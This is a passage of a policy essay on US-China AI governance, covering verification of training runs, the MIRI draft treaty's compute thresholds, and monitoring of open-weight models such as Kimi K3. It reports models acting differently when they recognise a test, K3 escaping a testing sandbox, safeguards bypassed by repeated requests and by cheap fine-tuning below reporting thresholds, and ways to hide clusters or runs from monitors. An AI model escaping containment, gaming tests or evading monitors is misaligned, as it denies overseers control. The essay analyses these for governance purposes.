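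However, a supporter's motive does not determine whether a rule is good. Bengio, who does not run one of the companies that would profit, asks for stricter rules than Amodei does. The more serious version of the charge is that the rules would burden small developers more than large ones. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes specialists and secure facilities, which cost a start-up about as much as a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Verification would add inspectors and paperwork. A rich company can pay for all this, and may even welcome the expense if it keeps others out. A developer that publishes its weights for free has no subscription income to cover it.

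Rules can be written to avoid most of this. They can apply only above a certain level of ability or training compute, which would exempt a university adapting a model for Kazakh or Thai. Public bodies can do the testing and pay for it, as CAISI already does when it downloads Chinese models. The rules would then cover only developers that spend very large sums on training, for whom the cost of a few embedded evaluators is small. This answers the complaint about cost fairly well. It helps less for a company that publishes a frontier model's weights, because the company cannot recall them after release, while the developer of a closed model can still correct it.

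The charge that safety is serving as an excuse for commercial advantage also fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Embedded evaluators burden the leading companies and hardly affect anyone else. A limit on the speed of frontier development would, if anything, help companies that trail the leaders. An agreement among a few large companies about how fast to improve their products is more suspicious. Competition law would forbid it in most industries, which is probably one of the legal difficulties Amodei has in mind. The chip limits protect American companies most directly, so they support the charge better than testing does.

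Karpf's objection is nearly the reverse of Xiao's. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but does not believe the industry can restrain itself. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he discusses the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. He argues that supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties, and that an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power behind it. Amodei's November principles partly address this objection, since they are meant for legislation.

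Legislation would require deciding who writes the rules, and the proposals made at the Security Council differ on this point. Common testing standards drawn up mainly by Anthropic and OpenAI would reflect how closed models work. Delangue's rule on agent traces would burden those two companies most, and would give smaller developers and foreign governments information that they cannot now get.

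## Why monitoring differs from a ban: the nuclear test talks and a draft AI treaty

The speakers at the Security Council asked for incident reports and common tests, and some also wanted licences or slower development. Governments can adopt some of these measures without the others, and several writers think they should start with monitoring.

### The argument for monitoring first

The case for starting with monitoring has four premises:

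1. Monitoring forbids nothing, so a country that accepts it can go on developing AI as before.
2. Governments therefore give up less by accepting monitoring than by accepting a ban.
3. Monitoring gives warning. A government that knows what its rival is training has time to prepare, and less reason to assume the worst.
4. Monitoring also produces the instruments, trained staff and records for checking a limit, should the governments ever agree on one.

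The conclusion is that two governments that cannot agree on a ban still have good reason to monitor each other's frontier AI.

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, makes most of this argument in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap" because both sides can keep developing AI while making surprises less harmful. He says the bargain requires each government to expect that a small lead in AI will not last, and to fear a sudden and expensive scramble to catch up more than it values secrecy. A government that expects a large lead to be permanent and decisive has no reason to warn anybody, since a warning gives the other side time to react. Trump's post "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" suggests that he may think this way, although he agreed to the incident channel.

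The idea that monitoring prepares the way for limits comes mainly from people who want limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears such AI could wipe out humanity. They know that no government is ready to sign, so they propose steps that begin with the United States and China sharing information.

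China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay and runner-up for a Carter Center prize, offers a milder version. It cites commercial aviation, where technicians agreed on how to measure before governments agreed on how to respond to the results. Engineers from both countries already draft AI standards together in an international committee, and the essay suggests that they also use it to work out how to measure dangerous abilities. The two countries have only about two dozen organisations at the frontier, which makes the job more manageable than policing trade.

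MacCarthy and Schonander want technical exchanges but not an arms-control-style deal. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, goes further and wants shared warning signs with enforceable brakes, which would combine monitoring with a limit.

Monitoring can forbid secret training runs, which qualifies the claim that it forbids nothing. Daley's own test case is an agreement that requires each country to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and makes undeclared runs of that size illegal. Companies could still train any model they wanted, but a military laboratory might consider the loss of secrecy serious.

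### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each government had made a political judgment about how much doubt it could accept. Inspections would have reduced that doubt but also given the inspectors a chance to spy.

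The talks on a complete ban failed. In August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, most of which they could hope to detect from outside each other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests, and both superpowers continued them for more than 25 years.

This precedent counts against the argument, because the two governments accepted a partial ban but could not agree on the monitoring. Monitoring is evidently not always easier to accept than a ban. A government can accept satellite pictures and voluntary notices with little difficulty, but it may find it harder to let foreign inspectors into a secret facility than to promise to give up something it can do without.

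The later history of test bans gives more support to the idea that monitoring makes limits possible. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty took effect only in 1990, after they had negotiated better verification. In 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods.

An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The United States and China both signed the treaty but never ratified it. Although it is still not in force, its monitoring stations are working and detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. Monitoring has therefore been useful for years without a legally binding ban.

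Daley notes that two decades would be far too slow for AI. He proposes that government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists try out monitoring methods in short cycles, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial joint ones.

### Notices of missile launches

In Moscow on 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. The agreement does not limit how many missiles either country may test.

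These notices have lasted longer than several treaties that set limits. When Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices. China signed its own launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009, and it gave the United States some advance notice of a missile it fired into the Pacific in September 2024.

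For AI, the equivalent would be advance notice of large training runs. Scher and colleagues put this in the second stage of their plan, together with a yearly confidential exchange about each country's most consequential AI systems. The exchange would cover the systems' purposes and capabilities and the hardware and data centres behind them, but not model weights or algorithms.

Missile launch notices are only partly comparable to a list of training runs. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a launch almost at once, so each country soon learns if the other has failed to give notice. It is hard to tell from outside a data centre when a training run begins, because the building and its power lines look much the same as before. Launch notices also prevent a test from being mistaken for an attack, and in that respect they resemble the incident channel more than a list of training runs.

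### The two lines in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft sets its limits by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and does not restrict smaller ones. Models that already exist when the treaty takes effect may receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

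Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Their draft limits training compute instead, which is easier to define and count. They set the limit low because they do not know at what level models become dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much compute as the draft would allow. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. The testing threshold in Biden's executive order was 100 times higher than the draft's limit.

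A compute limit also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

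The draft therefore also bans or controls research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips and kinds of AI beyond machine learning, though it exempts specialised work such as medical diagnosis. This is probably the hardest part to accept, because the authorities would have to stop people from developing ideas as well as from running large machines.

The treaty text requires more than monitoring for training runs between the 10^22 line and the higher one. Before such a run, the developer must hand over its training code and give supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can order a pause. This is a licensing system, because a Chinese inspector could stop an American company from training a model. In their commentary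 on the same article, however, Scher and colleagues describe a duty to report such runs, with no need for approval. That version would be monitoring, and the argument for starting with monitoring supports only that version.

A ban also needs enforcement. The draft treaty starts with diplomacy, trade restrictions and visa bans, but as a last resort it allows cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, including in countries that never joined. If a government refuses monitoring, the worst immediate result is that the other government learns less than it hoped.

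### How quickly different clusters reach the lines

Based on these lines, the draft treaty would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with the 16-bit numbers that the draft uses as its standard. Suppose a developer gets half of that speed in practice:

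- 16 chips × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second
- 10^22 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days
- 10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 125 million seconds, or about four years

Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. The table uses the slower processing speed for clusters of different sizes. The power figures cover only the chips, at 700 watts each. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' estimate of how soon the authorities could register such clusters after the treaty takes effect.

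| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Power | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 70 megawatts | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 7 megawatts | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 700 kilowatts | Day 10 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | 70 kilowatts | Day 100 |
| 16 | 14.5 days | 4 years | 11 kilowatts | Year 2 |

The largest chip clusters can break the ban fastest and are also the easiest to find. A site with 100,000 chips draws as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines, which are visible even on commercial satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate clusters of about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

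The draft treaty gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. That is soon enough to catch a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which would need more than three weeks to reach the ban's threshold. A site with 100,000 chips could finish a banned run before inspectors arrived, so monitors would have to watch it continuously. Daley argues that a system is useless for warning if it detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

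Small clusters are a bigger problem for the limit on further training. Sixteen unmonitored chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in under five months, so a patient group could exceed that limit by training an existing model further, including one whose weights anyone can download. Scher and colleagues accept that their technical body might have to lower the hardware threshold, for example to eight chips.

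### What monitors could learn, and what they would miss

Monitors need a claim they can test. "We develop AI responsibly" is too vague, but a company can show, at least in principle, that it trained nothing above 10^24 FLOP in one building in October. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how governments could turn broad aims into checkable claims. The Chinese and Western researchers treat verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary, and add that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing.

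The simplest tool is a register of chips. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to list its clusters above the threshold, with their location, the type and number of chips, and how they are connected. Each country would update its list at least every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. Monitors could follow new chips from the factory because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors.

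The register would show who is able to carry out a large training run, but not what the chips are doing, and it would miss any chips that their owners had hidden. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The owners of those chips would have the most reason to hide them, though American officials would presumably want them registered more than any others.

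Inspectors inside a data centre could easily recognise it as one and compare its contents with the register. The draft would also allow challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, up to 20 a year in each country. In the 1963 nuclear test talks, Washington asked for only seven. But each challenge inspection would need the consent of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection of itself.

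Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has nearly the opposite rule: an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. That rule would not work in a council of two. A right to a fixed number of inspections that neither government could veto would be simpler, though it would revive the 1963 argument over how many to allow. Even without such a right, the other government would learn something from a refusal.

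Inspectors cannot tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a new model or running a finished one for customers, so they need usage logs. An operator would declare each job, and monitors would rerun some of them to check the declarations. Monitors could also measure the site's electricity use, heat and network traffic. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so slower cables could prevent large training runs without stopping services to customers.

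Rerunning a job confirms that the operator described it correctly, but the operator may have left another job out of the log. Monitors would therefore have to account for all of the chips' time, including supposedly idle hours.

The draft also focuses on training because, in August 2025, it was not clear that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption is now doubtful, since Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI systems were helping to build their successors. Monitors would now have to find out what the models already in use are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to check.

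Hardware attestation could make the logs more trustworthy. Each chip would produce a cryptographically signed record of how its owner had used it, which monitors could check without seeing training details. Current chips are not secure enough for this to work against a determined government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reliable mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could retrofit chips in another one or two years if monitors already knew where the chips were. Attestation would still depend on the register because it would not reveal chips outside the system.

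None of these methods measures what a finished model can do, which requires testing the model itself. Under the draft, the technical body would test models between the two thresholds and use the results to decide whether to move the thresholds. It could give governments a summary of the results, but they would need the owners' permission to access models trained abroad.

Evaluation comes closest to measuring what people are worried about, but it usually happens after training. It can also miss an ability that the testers did not know how to bring out. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem Sheehan wanted the two countries to discuss.

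Comparing tests is risky because learning to detect a dangerous ability can be close to learning to create it. The Carnegie Endowment suggests weighing how much a technique improves a model's safety against how much it adds to the model's capability. Washington would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

Evaluation is also the only one of the five methods that the two governments could start without counting chips. The register would be the next to set up, since inspections, logs and attestation all require knowing where the hardware is.

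### Cheating and walking out

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the American think tank R Street Institute shortly before the Beijing summit, welcomes talks but advises Washington not to sign anything. It gives two historical warnings.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The five countries planned their fleets around these limits for about a decade. In 1934 Japan withdrew and began to build without restriction, leaving the others with fleets planned around limits that Japan no longer followed.

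The second warning is that a country can sign a treaty and secretly break it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while other members complied without knowing about it.

Both examples are strong arguments against a ban on large training runs. If American companies stopped at 10^24 FLOP and China secretly continued, the United States could lose its lead before anyone noticed. The MIRI draft requires a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and to give up its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision. The United States or China seems unlikely to comply after deciding that the treaty threatened its vital interests.

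The examples are much weaker arguments against monitoring. Japan's withdrawal hurt the other navies because they had held back their own construction. If China stopped giving notice of training runs, American companies would be no further behind than before, and the US government would know that something had changed. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so its failure is a reason to develop ways to verify compliance before relying on a promise. This is close to the fourth premise of the argument for monitoring.

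Secret cheating could still do some harm. A country might declare nine training runs and hide the tenth, and a rival that believed the list could be less prepared than if it had no list. Both governments would have to keep collecting their own intelligence and treat the declarations as one more source to check. The R Street Institute objects mainly to limits. It supports crisis channels and discussions of shared concerns because neither would constrain American development.

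### Can anyone count AI?

The R Street Institute also objects that AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage for a treaty to limit. Arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, another American think tank, call it a category error to apply this method to AI, a general-purpose technology used across the economy. Countries compete over the inputs to AI: computing power, chip factories, skilled people and electricity. Dodge and Hochberg consider none of these suitable for inspections or ceilings.

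Nobody can count "AI" the way Soviet and American inspectors counted missiles. A treaty that limited AI for military planning, for instance, would have to distinguish it from very similar software for planning deliveries. But chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and the operations they perform can be counted. A large training run also needs electricity, cooling and thousands of connected chips, which makes it more like a factory than a piece of software.

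Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal depends on tracking chips. They want strict controls to keep American technology from China, covering hardware, cloud services and even chips already abroad. No government could enforce such controls without a good idea of where the chips are and who uses them. The United States can also use this tracking for monitoring, although it would need the Chinese government's help or good intelligence to count the chips inside China.

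Their evidence of weak enforcement is more damaging. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services, which would let them train models on hardware in another country. A register that listed only the chips inside China would miss that training. Daley therefore expects any real system to need cooperation from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

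Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to ability, because many recent models gain ability by doing more computation when they answer a question, without any new training run. Daley still argues that large training runs are worth monitoring for now, because they are visible and produce evidence before a model is finished. He regards training compute as a warning sign that the two countries would have to revise as the technology changes. Revising a threshold is easier in a warning system than in a ban, since a badly placed threshold produces too few or too many notices in a warning system, but stops harmless work or permits dangerous work in a ban.

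### Secrets that leak through inspection

The strongest objection to monitoring itself is the risk of espionage, since the access that reassures one government may also show it the other's weaknesses. Daley takes this objection from research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control agreements are rare.

How much an inspector learns by accident depends on the technology. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have only one purpose, so a country can confirm that they exist without learning much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector may see commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Data centres are somewhere in between. To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor might need to know how the chips connect, how busy they are and what the job involves. The same facts could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power,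 which sites do national security work, and how a company trains its best models.

AI makes this worse. A rival could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. It could also store the data and analyse them years later with better tools. Daley describes how the problem feeds itself:

1. A government fears spying, so it restricts what monitors can see.
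2. The monitors become less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks mean more access, which increases the original fear of spying.

Opponents of a treaty can use real doubts about monitoring to argue against it. During the test-ban debates, they correctly pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity, though this would have been difficult to do and embarrassing if discovered. How much weight to give that possibility was a political choice, as is how small a hidden AI training run monitors must be able to detect.

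Daley's main remedy is filterability, his term. The monitoring system would separate the answer to the agreed question from other information, and let the inspected country check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. For a training run, the answer might be only that the run stayed below a certain size. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but no one has shown that this would work across a whole monitoring system against a hostile government.

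Under the MIRI draft, inspectors may not take data or storage devices from a training site, and those on challenge inspections may pass on only what concerns the agreement. But the draft's technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered. This helps each government judge compliance for itself, though it exposes much more than that judgment requires. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. They consider this drawback worth accepting to prevent human extinction, but a government that wanted only a warning system would have much less reason to accept it.

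The risk of leaks is therefore mostly an argument against inspections and detailed logs. A notice that a company will start a training run above 10^25 FLOP next month reveals part of its schedule but not its methods.

### The fear that a ban comes next

Monitoring is the first step towards a ban in the MIRI plan, as opponents of limits may suspect. Scher and colleagues set out six stages. The first two consist mostly of joint declarations, communication channels and exchanges of information. In the third, the United States and China lead negotiations on the compute ban, the chip rules and the research restrictions, and in the fourth the treaty takes effect. The R Street Institute worries about this kind of drift, and says that the naval treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks.

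China has its own reason to worry about a ban, which could make the current ranking in AI permanent. In 1963 its government denounced the test-ban treaty as a fraud that would protect the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. It refused to sign and tested its first bomb the following year. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) makes a similar accusation against American AI companies. Salib's argument that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place fits this history.

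Monitoring does not make a ban inevitable. The United States exchanged launch notices with the Soviet Union, and then for decades with Russia, without either side agreeing to stop missile tests. A ban would need a separate decision by both governments, and with better information they might decide they did not need one. Daley points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

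Still, supporters of monitoring cannot make the same case to everyone. Monitoring could later be used to check compliance with a limit, which Bengio or Amodei would see as an advantage and Trump as a drawback. A government that wanted the warnings without the later limit could insist that the agreement include an expiry date, or that no threshold for notices become a limit without a new agreement.

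It should also look closely at the kind of monitoring it accepts. Scher and colleagues want countries to gather their chips into fewer declared sites, partly so that other countries could find and destroy the chips more easily if someone broke the treaty. A general in either country would almost certainly see that a register of those sites could also be used as a list of targets. Shared testing methods and advance notice of training runs don't pose this threat, and neither requires moving chips.

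## Open-weight models: what publishing the weights does to monitoring

The two governments could use advance notices and a register of chips to learn who is training large models, but they would learn much less about what people do with a model once its developer has published the weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful case because government testers examined it before the weights came out and independent researchers did so afterwards.

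### What Moonshot released

Moonshot opened K3 to users through its own service on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. The launch came a month after the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026).

Anyone may download Moonshot AI's K3 model, but running it takes a company's budget. According to *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the weights, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). It uses about 104 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the files take up 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take 20 chips.

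Moonshot's licence for K3 is stricter than the one for its earlier K2, which only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. A company with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell K3 as a cloud service. *Kimi's tightrope*, an article in the newsletter Interconnected, calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. People who run K3 for their own purposes do not have to contact Moonshot.

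K3 came close to the best closed models available to the public. Moonshot reports that K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 beat both at finding information on the web, but it scored 43.5 to Fable 5's 53.3 on a set of very hard exam questions. Moonshot concedes in its technical report that K3 is a little behind both models overall, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

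Some of these comparisons may overstate K3's relative performance. In one long coding test, Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered Fable 5's score.

### Tests before and after the release

Four days before the weights came out, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published a joint assessment. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of test:

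- **Exploiting known flaws.** The testers gave K3 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 did not get as far as running its own code on the target in any of them. The most capable models managed this for 20 flaws on average.
- **Attacking a simulated company network.** K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average. The best American models reached 28.5, and GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at such work, reached 11.

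K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, but AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 could attack a small, weakly protected company network by itself if someone gave it a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

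These results were fairly reassuring about K3, but the evidence was thin. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only some of their cyber tests, and they did not cover biological weapons or loss of control. AISI had planned to run its usual cyber tests on K3 once the weights were public, when the results could no longer affect the decision to publish.

Moonshot's description of K3 lists dozens of scores but no safety results. The company's 47-page technical report does include its own evaluation of cyber abilities, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes.

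An independent audit, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), followed on 10 August. It compared Moonshot's own service, which has a filter, with the published weights hosted by another company without a filter. The audit covered honesty, resistance to manipulation and the model's awareness of being tested, among other things. The comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because K3 reasoned before answering in only one of the two setups. But an outsider could attempt it only because the weights were public.

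Also in August, the American firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, during a test the firm ran with free software from AISI. The model reached information outside the sandbox but did not try to break into other companies' websites (Insurance Journal, 2026). The researchers said K3 lacked guardrails. They also expected that other strong models with similar access could find the same shortcut, according to Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. This suggests that the escape was partly due to a weakness in the sandbox.

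Moonshot could correct its own service, but for everybody else it could only publish a new version and hope that they adopted it. If the model had been closed, Moonshot could have changed the model's behaviour for every user at once.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. By this measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

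Other estimates look at narrower abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, consider only cyber abilities.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Behind closed models by |
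|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Several | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and by 3 December another 29 days had passed.

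AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models through most of 2025, so open models have been catching up at cyber work. But AISI warns against treating this trend as a forecast. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and it could not tell from its test how soon open models would match them.

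Some evidence suggests that open-weight models are getting closer to closed ones. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* used a set of long cyber tasks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved some of these tasks early in 2026, and K3, an open-weight model, has now solved some too. The strongest closed models still had a clear lead on the hardest operations.

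The gap between closed and open models gives governments a warning period. If testers find a dangerous cyber ability in an American closed model, governments should expect a downloadable model, quite possibly a Chinese one, to have it within roughly half a year. The warning may be longer for anyone who can test models before their release, since companies often have stronger models than the ones they have released.

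Safeguards on open models are weak as well as removable. AISI's testers met few refusals, mainly from DeepSeek V4-Pro, and got past them by repeating the request a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison, but seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI adds that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however good they are.

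### Which kinds of monitoring survive

Monitoring does not all stop working at the same moment. It helps to follow a model from training to use:

1. **Training.** A register of chips or a notice of a large training run works in the same way whether or not the developer intends to publish the weights.
2. **Evaluation before release.** Testers can examine the model, and a bad result can still lead the developer to fix it or keep it private. For an open-weight model this is the last such opportunity.
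3. **Publication.** People copy the files to their own computers. The developer can delete the original download but cannot recall the copies.
4. **Use.** The developer of a closed model can log requests, filter them and ban accounts. Someone who runs a private copy sends the developer nothing and has no account to ban.
5. **Modification.** Users can train the model further, including to stop it refusing requests. An evaluation of the original may no longer describe what they are running.
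6. **Incidents.** The developer has no logs of a private copy, so the victim, or a company hosting the model, will probably notice an attack first.

AISI calls the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when a model has dangerous abilities. There are too many copies to recall. In July, an official at China's industry ministry put worldwide downloads of Chinese open-source models at more than 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Many of these were probably repeat or automated downloads, but a government would still have no realistic way to find the remaining copies.

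Cloud companies can take over some of the monitoring. Most people who want to use K3 will pay a host to run it rather than buy 20 H100s. The host can keep logs and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does. The licence also requires nearly every commercial host to have an agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot presumably wrote that clause to make money, but it could use the agreements to require hosts to watch for attacks and report them.

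This would cover many ordinary criminals, who rent their hardware, but not groups that own their hardware or ignore the licence. Smaller open-weight models need far fewer chips, which makes it easier to own the hardware to run them.

### A training run too small to notice

Suppose a group downloads an open-weight model with 30 billion active parameters (those it uses for each token) and trains it further on 1 billion tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

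- 6 × 30 billion × 1 billion = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP
- 1.8 × 10^20 ÷ 10^22 = 0.018, or 1.8%

The run uses less than 2% of the MIRI draft's 10^22 FLOP threshold for supervision. Eight H100s at half their top speed would finish it in about twelve and a half hours. Using K3 with the same text would take about 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, still only about 6% of the threshold, although K3 would need many more chips to fit in memory.

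A billion tokens, or roughly 750 million English words, is also a generous assumption. A group that only wanted to stop a model from refusing requests would usually need far less. According to AISI, anyone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

Lowering the reporting threshold would not solve the problem. It would have to fall by a factor of more than 50 to cover this run, and universities and hospitals would then have to report routine work, such as adapting a model to a local language. Developing countries want open weights largely for that kind of work. Officials would also have trouble using the reports to tell a Kazakh language project from an attempt to build a hacking tool, because both use similar amounts of computing power.

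The original training of a frontier model is much easier to notice. A model with as many active parameters as K3 passes the draft's upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP after training on about 1.6 trillion tokens, and developers now usually train on several times that. Thresholds can therefore show who is making a new frontier model, but they are nearly useless for tracking what others do with it.

### What governments and users gain

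Publishing the weights also makes outside inspection easier, because testers can examine the model directly, without going through the company's filters or employees. An AISI team's research on models' inner workings depends partly on access to weights. Outsiders can find problems that the developer missed or chose not to disclose.

NVIDIA lists the size, collection and labelling of K3's training data as undisclosed. Inspectors can therefore not check whether Moonshot trained K3 on dangerous biological information or another company's outputs, although they can observe what the model does. Chinese developers are not unusual in withholding such details. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

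Local control matters in rich countries as well as developing ones. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and released its weights, data and code.

Defenders as well as attackers benefit from open models. In July, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese one when closed models refused to help it. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that in tests by two security companies, GLM-5.2 compared well with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, at half the cost. The saving can be larger. A single run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. At that price, a small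 hospital could check its own systems much more often, but a criminal could also attempt many more attacks.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find. If a hospital finds a flaw and leaves it unrepaired for a year, the main result is that the flaw has become easier for others to find.

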